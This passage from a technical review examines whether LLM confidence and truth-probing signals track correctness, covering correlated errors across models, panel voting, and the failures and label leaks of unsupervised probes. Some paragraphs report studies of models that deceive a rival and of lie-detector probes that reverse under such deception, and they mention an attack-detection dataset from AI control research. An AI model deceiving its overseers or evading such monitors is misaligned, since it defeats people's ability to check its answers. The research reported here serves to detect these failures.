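| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Expected from the shuffle | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
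| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

If two models both overuse C, their wrong answers will match more than one third of the time, the rate expected from picking evenly among three wrong options, even if they share no misconception. To account for this in the baseline, Ding shuffled each model's wrong answers among the items and counted how often they matched. Shuffling preserves how often each model picks each letter but breaks any link to the content.

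Shuffling wrong answers between items can place an answer on an item where that letter is correct, so it can't match another wrong answer there. Unless the shuffle prevents this, it underestimates how many matches would occur by chance. A better version would swap answers only between items with the same correct letter. The results for Haiku and Sonnet hold even with a fixed chance match rate of one third, with p-values of about 0.009 and 0.004, but the p-value for Opus rises to 0.18.

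The counts are too small to show that Opus shares fewer errors with GPT-4.1 than the others do. The 95% interval is about 0.42 to 0.85 for 10 out of 15 and 0.25 to 0.75 for 6 out of 12. The three comparisons also reuse the same GPT-4.1 answers. The shared errors would have passed an ordinary confidence check, because GPT-4.1's average self-consistency on them was between 0.84 and 0.93.

In the same study, Opus was the most self-consistent of the three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions (0.94 on average), but it was less accurate than Sonnet (58% versus 63%). The correlation between self-consistency and correctness was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet. This resembles the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but with ten samples per question, the intervals overlap.

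Some apparent shared errors may come from wrong answer keys. All four models missed six of the 46 items, including one where they all answered D and the key was B. In a 2026 paper on statistics exams, also called *Beyond Accuracy*, researchers reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of one exam.

Near-duplicate models and preferences for certain answer letters can also create patterns that look like shared misconceptions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of MMLU questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. After accounting for overall skill, the largest pattern followed the answer letter, mainly because one small model answered A 81% of the time. When a question counted as right only if the model got it right in all four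 rotations of the answer options, a marginal excess of this grouping remained. That excess disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama 3 and 3.1.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, it estimates from the other 36 how often wrong answers to a question coincide. This baseline accounts for wrong options that nearly every model picks, so it is suited to testing whether two models are unusually alike. It is unsuitable for deciding whether to trust their agreement, because if every model picks the same wrong option, the baseline treats that shared error as expected and the pair looks independent. The formula above should therefore use the uncorrected E, whatever causes the matches.

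### Error correlation across many models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured E for 71 models on MMLU. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. For 349 models on a question set with mostly ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

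Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. For two models at 80% on four-option items, it is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.65, so an observed agreement of 0.75 gives a CAPA of 0.28. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues argue that difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

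One of two other possible causes is that better models reject the implausible options, which leaves only the most tempting wrong answer. This fits Fei and colleagues' finding that the wrong option a model prefers depends on its ability. Using wrong answers alone, they recovered almost the same ranking of the models as with the full data (a rank correlation of 0.94).

The other is errors in the answer key. Suppose two models make independent, evenly scattered errors on four-option items, but 3% of the keys are wrong. When both models give the true answer to a miskeyed item, it counts as a shared error. For models that are truly right on 60% of items, the measured E would be 0.36, close to the 0.33 expected with a correct key. At 80% accuracy it would be 0.50, and at 95% it would be 0.89. Measured E would therefore rise steeply with accuracy even if the models' errors were independent. Key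 errors probably can't explain the high agreement among weaker models, but anyone measuring this trend on strong models should first check the keys of the shared errors.

There is little evidence on the newest models. *FinGREAT* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate at classifying 483 financial passages, and that both misclassified 27 of the 43 passages that either got wrong. Each model therefore made 35 errors, and independent errors would overlap on only two or three passages. The overlap doesn't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers, and some of the shared errors may be on ambiguous passages.

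Models also don't seem to be converging quickly on questions that have no right answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to make free choices, such as naming a language or a colour. Later releases from six large providers gave slightly more common answers (a correlation of −0.27 between release order and how unusual the answers were). Within the same size class, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was indistinguishable from zero.

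### What a panel's vote is worth

Researchers often express error correlation as a number of effective votes,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. With ρ at 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation no number of models could exceed 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%.

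The panel was still more accurate when it was unanimous. It was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine agreed, compared with about 63% of the rest. Voters with independent errors would have been right on more than 99.9% of unanimous items. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the panel's overall shortfall to shared difficulty, but measured difficulty by sorting items into just three bands of human disagreement, which probably misses much of what makes an item hard for models. Each reference answer was also the majority view of 100 people, and items were chosen partly because people disagreed about them, so some of the "errors" are defensible minority views.

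Voting can help even when models share many errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge set-ups were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared wrong answers, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Identifying the best model requires an answer key, though, so someone without one may have to rely on the vote.

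Choosing different kinds of models helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou estimated how similarly two models write by measuring how well their replies to unrelated prompts compress together. Under majority vote, panels of five models chosen for low similarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. Right answers increased only slightly, so much of the reduction came from panels reaching no majority on questions they would otherwise have answered wrong.

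### Where agreement works

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models. Agreement across the models had a higher average AUROC on all ten sets of open-ended tasks, with a gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. It helped most where a single model was very consistent, which is where self-consistency is least informative. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70.

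A second model can also help without writing its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) use it to measure how improbable the words of the first model's answer are. On MMLU, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The gain didn't depend on the second model being much more accurate. But on trivia questions without a supporting text, Qwen2.5-7B's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.75 for the improbability of its answers under Llama 3 8B.

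These results are compatible with the failures because the errors are distributed differently. Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement works best on tasks where models give similar answers when they are right and different answers when they are wrong. It worked less well on summaries, where good answers also differ. On a yes-or-no question, models that are wrong must all give the same answer, and on a four-option question with one tempting distractor, they are more likely to.

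Programs can check maths answers and discard the wrong ones, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues offer as another explanation for why repeated sampling succeeds in maths. That can't be the whole reason, because Wang and colleagues' original majority vote improved accuracy on school maths without a checker. The data from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues fit the scattering explanation better. On AIME problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up only 20% to 63% of the wrong responses. On an easier maths set, it made up 65% to 87%, but models had a wrong majority on at most 26% of those problems, so voting could still succeed on the rest.

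An experimenter can measure this concentration directly on a labeled sample of the items she cares about. For one model, she compares self-consistency when the majority answer is right with self-consistency when it is wrong. For two models, she counts R, W and E and puts them into the formula. The overall error correlation is a poor substitute because it counts two different wrong answers to the same question as a shared failure, even though she could have taken the disagreement as a warning.

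## Checking that the signal follows truth and that no labels leaked in

A signal can mislead even when the model can answer the questions correctly, because its method may track something other than truth. The risk is greatest for methods fitted to a whole dataset, such as contrast-consistent search and internal coherence maximization. These methods search for a consistent way to split the data in two, and the most prominent split may be between left-wing and right-wing statements, or between long and short ones. Their measured accuracy can also be too high if someone used the answer key while building them.

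### What the contrast-consistent search loss rewards

Before fitting contrast-consistent search to its pairs of activations, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" version of every question and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, which removes most of the difference between the two words. They then fit a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability. It gives p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, and the fitting minimises the average over all questions of

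loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The prediction is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

Neither term of the loss measures truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe with p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h* detects only whether the word count is even, but its first term is (*h* − *h*)² = 0 and its second is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0.

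They also prove that an imperfect probe can be turned into any other classifier without increasing its loss. For example, swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on one question flips the answer but leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. Repeating the swap on other questions can produce any set of answers.

These proofs concern what the loss allows, but they don't show that a model's activations contain a usable record of word counts, or that fitting a probe would find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that which probe fitting finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, so the question needs experiments.

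They ran several experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the first, the methods had to sort film reviews into positive and negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50%. Many runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting point, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

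In the second experiment, each prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in Alice's opinion, so the result doesn't show that the methods found a representation of what Alice believes.

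The third experiment is harder to explain that way, because Alice gave no opinion on the item being tested. The task was to identify the topic of a text. Earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer Alice would give on companies, while doing well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

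One of these was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most and ignores the rule about negations. Still, its answers generally agreed with those of contrast-consistent search more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Emmons, which found PCA about 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search in Burns and colleagues' results. The method's success therefore seems to come mostly from the paired activations and little from the loss.

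There is some evidence, however, that a probe can follow truth when a model's outputs don't. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the models, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

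Farquhar and colleagues suspect that too many features behave like truth for researchers to list them all and pick the right one. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own.

### Varying one feature while truth stays fixed

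Random words are an artificial distraction. Canavan and colleagues built more realistic tests, each removing one convenient property of ordinary benchmarks. They used Llama 3.1 models without post-training and had them judge claims without reasoning first.

| Method | How it scores a claim |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" |
| Random few-shot | Does the same after examples with random labels |
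| Bootstrapped few-shot | Does the same after examples that carry the model's own earlier labels |
| Random direction | Projects the activations onto a random direction |
| Contrast-consistent search, PCA | Fit a direction to unlabelled pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Fits a direction to labelled statements about which number is larger |
| Combined probe | Adds the easy-to-hard loss to that of contrast-consistent search |
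| Ensembles | Combine 128 or 256 random directions or PCA components, weighted by mutual agreement or by success on the easy statements |
| Ceilings | Use true labels, in the prompt or to fit a probe |

The first set of tests added prominent features to the text that were unrelated to whether a solution was right. Each item was a school maths problem from GSM8K with one right and one wrong solution. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. In others, a randomly chosen solution had extra punctuation or a different tense.

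The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation, and within 2 with a changed tense. To run the same test on a multiple-choice subset, an experimenter can add "a professor said the answer is B" to the prompt, with the letter drawn at random, and measure how far the signal moves towards that option. The items, the answer key and the difficulty stay the same.

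Two other datasets already contained a competing feature. LIAR contains political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. The methods' labels mostly matched leaning when the prompt was about leaning, but when it was about factual correctness, the labels from every method except the PCA ensembles still matched leaning better. The other dataset contains news-site comments, and the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit. The labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, sexual explicitness.

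Canavan and colleagues infer that political leaning is more salient in the model than truth. That's plausible, but a small model may also not encode whether many political statements are true. Only a supervised ceiling well above chance on the same statements would show that the model encoded this information and the methods failed to find it.

The second challenge was an unbalanced training set, which matters because of the subtraction step. Suppose truth shifts an activation by +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. If a fraction *q* of the claims are right, the average shift in the "Yes" group is 2*q* − 1. Subtracting this average leaves a shift of 2(1 − *q*) for right claims and −2*q* for wrong ones, with a variance of 4*q*(1 − *q*). The variance is 1 for a balanced set, 0.04 when 99% of the claims are right and zero when all are. When nearly all the claims are right, truth varies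 too little in the training set for an unsupervised method to detect it.

The results only partly matched this reasoning. Contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse with a training set of only right GSM8K solutions than with a balanced set, as expected, but with only wrong solutions they did as well as with the balanced set or better. One possible reason is that the model represents some wrong solutions as more convincing than others, so they still vary in something close to truth.

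A more realistic dataset, Ctrl-Z, contains sequences of ten computer commands that are either safe or part of an attack. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those sequences. That probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while 0.75 was possible with a balanced training set. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same experiments, partly attributes the weak results, even on balanced data, to salient features such as length.

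In Ctrl-Z, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could do better than chance by recognising the weaker model's style. The scores may therefore overstate how well these methods detect attacks.

The same problem can affect a signal fitted to a strong model's benchmark answers, of which 95% may be right. An experimenter can test for it by fitting the signal separately on subsets with different shares of right answers and evaluating each fitted version on the same held-out items.

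For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions such as support for gun rights. A good method should give the opinions intermediate scores, since they are neither true nor false. The measure was

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all scores,

with both groups given equal weight. It is 100% if every opinion gets the average maths score and 50% if the two groups have the same distribution of scores. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths.

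The methods failed in different ways. Contrast-consistent search largely separated maths from politics, which reflects the odd mixture of topics more than confidence. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. Self-consistency could easily fail as bootstrapped prompting did, because a model can give the same opinion in all fifty samples. Adding a few dozen four-option questions of taste to a benchmark would show whether a signal is as high on those as on factual questions.

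No method was reliable across the three challenges. Combining methods sometimes helped, but the PCA ensembles that helped on LIAR failed on the news comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the maths problems that included the professor's opinion and found no appreciable gain.

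### How labels get into an unsupervised method

A method can also look better than it is because its designers used labels without training on them. Most often, they use labels to choose the sign of a direction, which contrast-consistent search does not determine. Burns and colleagues score both signs on the test set and report the better result. Canavan and colleagues also choose the sign by AUROC, and they use the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on unmodified GSM8K.

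Suppose a probe has no information about which answers are correct, and the test has 100 yes-or-no items. Its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Reporting whichever sign of the probe scores higher raises the expected accuracy to 54%. Also choosing the best of 32 layers raises it to about 62% if the layers' errors are independent, or somewhat less if they aren't.

This inflation nearly disappears with thousands of items, but using labels to choose the sign can still hide a complete failure. A probe that follows a popular misconception might rank wrong answers above right ones and have an AUROC of 0.10. Flipping the sign raises that to 0.90, but nobody could use labels to make that choice on questions without an answer key.

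Burns and colleagues describe how conjunctions could in principle be used to find the sign without labels, since "A and B" can't be true more often than A alone. A practical alternative is to fix the sign using a few easy labelled questions, report that they were used, and keep the same sign for every other dataset.

Choosing the prompt by its accuracy also leaks labels, whether the signal comes from activations or stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues got better accuracy from Chinchilla's activations when they added an instruction to interpret questions literally, but the method gives no reason to prefer that wording. Stopping a search when its accuracy peaks uses the labels too.

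Some choices avoid the problem because they don't require an answer key. Burns and colleagues ran each fit ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Wen and colleagues adjusted one setting of internal coherence maximization according to how fast the search was progressing.

### A leak in the grouping of answers

Hidden supervision can also come from the structure of a dataset. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found an example in the TruthfulQA experiments by Wen and colleagues. TruthfulQA lists several answers to each question, and the task is to label each answer true or false. Internal coherence maximization needs a rule for which labels contradict each other.

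Wen and colleagues state the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in practice came from the answer key. Two answers had to receive the same label if their true labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. The answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the key gives all four the same label. A model might well accept Saint Petersburg because it is large and not a capital. But the model can easily reject London, and the rule then forces it to reject the other three. It therefore labels Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about that city's size.

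The gain can be large. Suppose a model judges single answers correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, and a question has seven answers. If the method knows which answers share a label, it only has to decide which group is true. Following the majority of the seven judgements identifies the true group 87% of the time, and all seven labels are then correct. Accuracy rises by 17 points with no improvement in the model's judgement.

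The rule that exactly one option is right doesn't leak labels, because it follows from the multiple-choice format. Any rule passes this test if someone could have written it without seeing the answer key.

Wen and colleagues checked for leaks because their results seemed too good. They copied the data to a file without labels and reran the method, and one of them reproduced the findings on another model with separate code. But deleting the labels wouldn't remove this leak if the file still contained the groups built from them.

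Scoring the method against a shuffled key catches some leaks, but not the use of the key to build the groups. If someone chose the best sign and layer using the key, accuracy against a shuffled key will also be above 50%. If someone built the groups from a shuffled key, the method would get each question entirely right or entirely wrong, and its average would still be about 50%. The only safe course is for the person who writes the consistency rules to work without the key.

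### Internal coherence maximization and its simpler rivals

Internal coherence maximization produced the strongest accuracy results of any method in this section. Wen and colleagues used it to label a training set, fine-tuned or prompted a Llama 3 model with those labels, and tested the model on new items. In Alpaca, the model picks the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. The last dataset is the blog-author task from the first section.

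| Dataset | Zero-shot | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) |
| Author's gender | About 65% | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

A common summary is the share of the gap recovered:

(method − zero-shot) / (supervised ceiling − zero-shot).

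On GSM8K this is 29.0/30.1, or 96%. How impressive that is depends on how hard the gap was to close, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that much simpler methods close most of it.

They began by putting a few examples in the prompt, labelling half of them true and half false at random, and asking the model about a new item. This recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of correct labels. The random labels can't have taught the model which answers were right, so the examples must have helped by showing it the format and the kind of task.

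Most of the remaining improvement came from bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions become the examples for its next round of predictions, and from correcting contradictions after each round. Together, these two steps recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. The simple methods don't optimise mutual predictability, the central score in Wen and colleagues' method, although bootstrapping may raise it indirectly.

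Part of the gap came from weak prompts. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a space, which Llama models handle badly because they normally attach the space to the start of the next word. When given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space raised zero-shot accuracy slightly and raised accuracy with random labels more. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% and a ceiling of 78%. This gap of about 3 points is smaller than the 15 points implied by the original figures, possibly because of such prompt differences.

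The simple methods also fell behind fine-tuning on correct labels when the training set grew from about 2,000 items to 30,000. Fine-tuning gained about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some dropped to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large labelled set adds knowledge to the model, while unsupervised methods only draw out knowledge already in it. They didn't test internal coherence maximization on the larger set.

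They couldn't reproduce the original method either. When they ran Wen and colleagues' published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Reporting the peak would have been unfair because finding it requires labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

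The original authors confirmed that the settings matched theirs, but no published reply from them explains the collapse. Fabien Roger is an author of both the follow-up and the later version of the original paper, so the two groups overlap. Under Wen and colleagues' online announcement, the follow-up project's mentor wrote that its results left them more doubtful that mutual predictability is "load-bearing". Another person who tried to replicate the work also found that logical consistency mattered more.

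Wen and colleagues still describe mutual predictability as the most important term, and they have some evidence for this. When they removed the consistency rule on TruthfulQA, results became only moderately worse, which also suggests that the leak explains only part of the 90.9%. On Alpaca, however, the search without the rule almost always gave every item the same label.

They also compared their labels with true labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Prompts with the method's own labels worked much better. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeats this comparison on four datasets about people's values and opinions, and reports that the method's labels worked about as well as true ones (71.7% against 71.2% on a survey of opinions across countries). Both results show that coherent labels make better examples than equally accurate incoherent ones, but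 not that coherence finds truth, since mistakes that fit a single concept are also easier for a model to learn from.

The evidence therefore suggests that a model without post-training can often reach much higher accuracy than it does with a bare prompt. Several methods that need few resources can achieve this improvement when truth is the most prominent feature of the data. It is unclear whether internal coherence maximization adds much to those methods.

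### The baselines a claim needs

Anyone who says that a fitted signal tracks truth should report several other scores on the same items.

| Comparison | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, with the best prompt found without labels | The model's plain answer is just as good |
| Examples with random labels | The gain comes from showing the format |
| A random direction, with the same choice of sign and layer | The gain comes from the paired activations or from the selection |
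| A supervised ceiling | The model doesn't hold the information |
| Items where a tempting feature disagrees with truth | The signal follows that feature |

The choice of zero-shot baseline can change the conclusion. Burns and colleagues' method recovered 40% of the gap between plain zero-shot prompting, at 62.8%, and the supervised ceiling. It recovered 24% of the gap when measured from the 67.2% baseline given in the first section, which was adjusted to give each answer equally often. That adjustment assumes that the right answers are evenly split, which was true because the researchers had balanced the datasets.

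A random direction is a better baseline than a coin toss because it can score well above chance. If nearly all the variation between paired activations lies along a single line, and that line separates true from false, almost any direction will sort the items correctly once someone has chosen its sign. A fitted probe's contribution is therefore only the accuracy it gains over random directions.

The ceiling for an unsupervised signal has to come from a probe trained on correctness labels. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained to predict semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, failed to separate right from wrong answers, while probes trained on correctness succeeded. The activations therefore contained information about correctness, but uncertainty was the wrong training target for extracting it.

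The last comparison is the most important because the other four can all look good when the signal follows the wrong feature. Suppose a signal is high for answers that experts endorse and low for the rest, and experts endorse 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.80 over all the answers, 1.00 on those the experts judge correctly, and 0 on those they misjudge. A signal that followed truth would do about equally well on both groups.

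Labels don't remove this risk. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines models that tell an ally the truth and deceive a rival. In the ally cases, what is true always coincides with what the model does, so a probe fitted with correct labels on those cases alone can't separate the two. Its AUROC on the rival cases was 0.006, an almost perfect reversal. A probe fitted on both kinds of case scored 1.000. In two other set-ups, the probe fitted on ally cases scored 0.815 and 0.969 rather than reversing, so the outcome is hard to predict without running the test.

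*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a similar result for probes from earlier research. Most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on one dataset. On a test where truth and compliance conflicted, every probe fell below chance except one whose scores were reversed throughout.

For a multiple-choice benchmark, the experimenter can build such a subset from items where the popular answer is wrong, where a stated expert opinion is wrong, or where the right option is the shortest. She should choose these features before computing the signal, and she needs enough right and wrong answers in each group to estimate an AUROC. The test covers only features she has thought of and items whose correct answers she knows, so even after a good result, the signal may still follow a feature nobody tested.

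## What a measured relation permits: abstaining, routing and training

In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's self-consistency tracked correctness too weakly to be used for deciding which GPQA answers to trust. But a signal unrelated to correctness can still show when to stop drawing samples. How strong the relation must be depends on what the signal is used to predict, which differs between abstaining, routing, sampling and training.

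### Choosing a threshold for abstaining

A model that abstains answers only when its signal reaches a threshold. Suppose a user will accept at most 10% wrong answers among those the model gives. The experimenter draws ten samples for each of 200 labelled items and counts the errors at each threshold (the figures are invented):

| Lowest self-consistency accepted | Answers given | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
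|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90 | 3 | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| 0.9 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.8 | 145 | 13 | 9.0% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 160 | 21 | 13.1% | 18.3% |

A threshold of 0.8 gives the most answers while keeping the error rate under 10%. She tries it on 200 new items from the same benchmark, and 18 of 148 answers are wrong, or 12.2%. The higher rate is unsurprising, because the 13 errors behind the first estimate were too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and picking the most permissive threshold that passes favours one that passed by luck.

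The last column allows for this by giving the error rate at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time. Using that column, she would choose a threshold of 0.9. On the new items, 8 of 118 answers are then wrong, or 6.8%, but the model answers only about 60% of the items instead of nearly three quarters. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets thresholds by an upper bound of this kind. Because she is testing several thresholds, she should start with the strictest and stop at the first one that fails, which keeps the overall chance of a bad choice at 5%. Strict targets need many labels. For a limit of 2%, she would need at least 149 accepted answers with no errors.

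A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a suitable threshold exists, because the error rate above any threshold also depends on how often the model is wrong overall. Of the Claude models Ding checked, Sonnet 4.6 had the most informative self-consistency, but 20% of its answers with a self-consistency of at least 0.8 were wrong. That error rate might be acceptable for a first draft that someone will check, but not for an unreviewed medical answer.

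Controlling how often a model abstains is much easier than controlling how often it errs. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds on one half of a test set to reach a chosen abstention rate, and the rate on the other half missed the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. Every item helps to estimate the abstention rate, whereas the error rate is estimated from only a handful of mistakes. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) chose thresholds for a target error rate 100 times, each time with a fresh calibration set. The results varied, which the paper attributes to the small amount of data.

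The upper bound also holds only for new items from the same source. A threshold set on sociology questions may let through far too many errors on algebra questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tests abstention mainly on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and leaves open whether its thresholds carry over to other datasets.

Some real questions have no right answer, for example because they assume something false. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) sets one limit on answering such questions and another on wrong answers to ordinary ones. With a separate threshold for each, a model with 8 billion parameters met both limits while still giving 75% of its correct answers, compared with 31% with a single threshold. The limit on wrong answers was a lenient 50%, but whether a model could meet it still depended on its accuracy. Most multiple-choice benchmarks contain only answerable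 questions, so a threshold chosen on one does not protect against answering unanswerable questions.

### Sending hard items to a stronger model

Routing means letting a cheap model answer most items and sending the rest to a more expensive one. The effect on accuracy is

gain = share of items sent × (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy, both on those items).

A signal that finds the weak model's errors does not measure whether the strong model would answer those items correctly. If the strong model misses the same items, routing them to it does not improve accuracy.

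Ding simulated a router that started with the cheapest model and sent low-agreement questions towards GPT-4.1. At its best setting, the router was 36% accurate, against 34% for random routing. But GPT-4.1 mini alone scored 40%, and GPT-4.1 alone scored 33%. (These figures match the average over GPQA and AIME, although Ding labels them as GPQA results.) Self-consistency carried some information, but the router used it to send hard questions to a model that was no better at them. A perfect router, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, would have reached 44%.

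Bao and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two weaker models, Gemma and Phi, on the 200 competition problems, using the difficulty bands described earlier to see where a stronger model helps most.

| Difficulty | Problems | Weaker models | GPT-5.4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 33 | 0% | 33% | +33 points |
| Hard | 35 | 23% | 69% | +46 points |
| Easy | 37 | 61% | 92% | +31 points |
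| Easiest | 95 | 100% | 94% | −6 points |

Sending the 35 problems in the hard band to GPT-5.4 would gain 16 right answers, and sending the 33 in the hardest band would gain 11. The weaker models' scores of exactly 0% and 100% suggest that their own answers helped define the bands, which would exaggerate the pattern at both ends. Still, it makes sense that the best items to send are those the weak model often misses and the strong model usually gets right.

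Bao and colleagues therefore sent items with middling perturbation consistency to GPT-5.5, but not those where it was very low or very high. For each of four datasets, they chose the two cutoffs on 30 items and tested them on 70 others. The method scored 0.3 points higher than the best alternative in both tests with Qwen3-8B, and 0.7 and 4.4 points higher in the two tests with Phi-4.

With 280 test items per weak model, each item accounts for 0.36 points, so three of the four gains amount to two items or fewer. Only the gain of 4.4 points, about 12 items, suggests a real benefit. In three of the four tests, the best alternative was random routing, so routing by solution length, token entropy or a single consistency cutoff did no better than chance. Thirty items are also very few for choosing two cutoffs.

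### Saving samples

Agreement works much better for deciding how many samples to draw. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and the majority answer was wrong 60.3% of the time either way. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the rule used 82% fewer samples.

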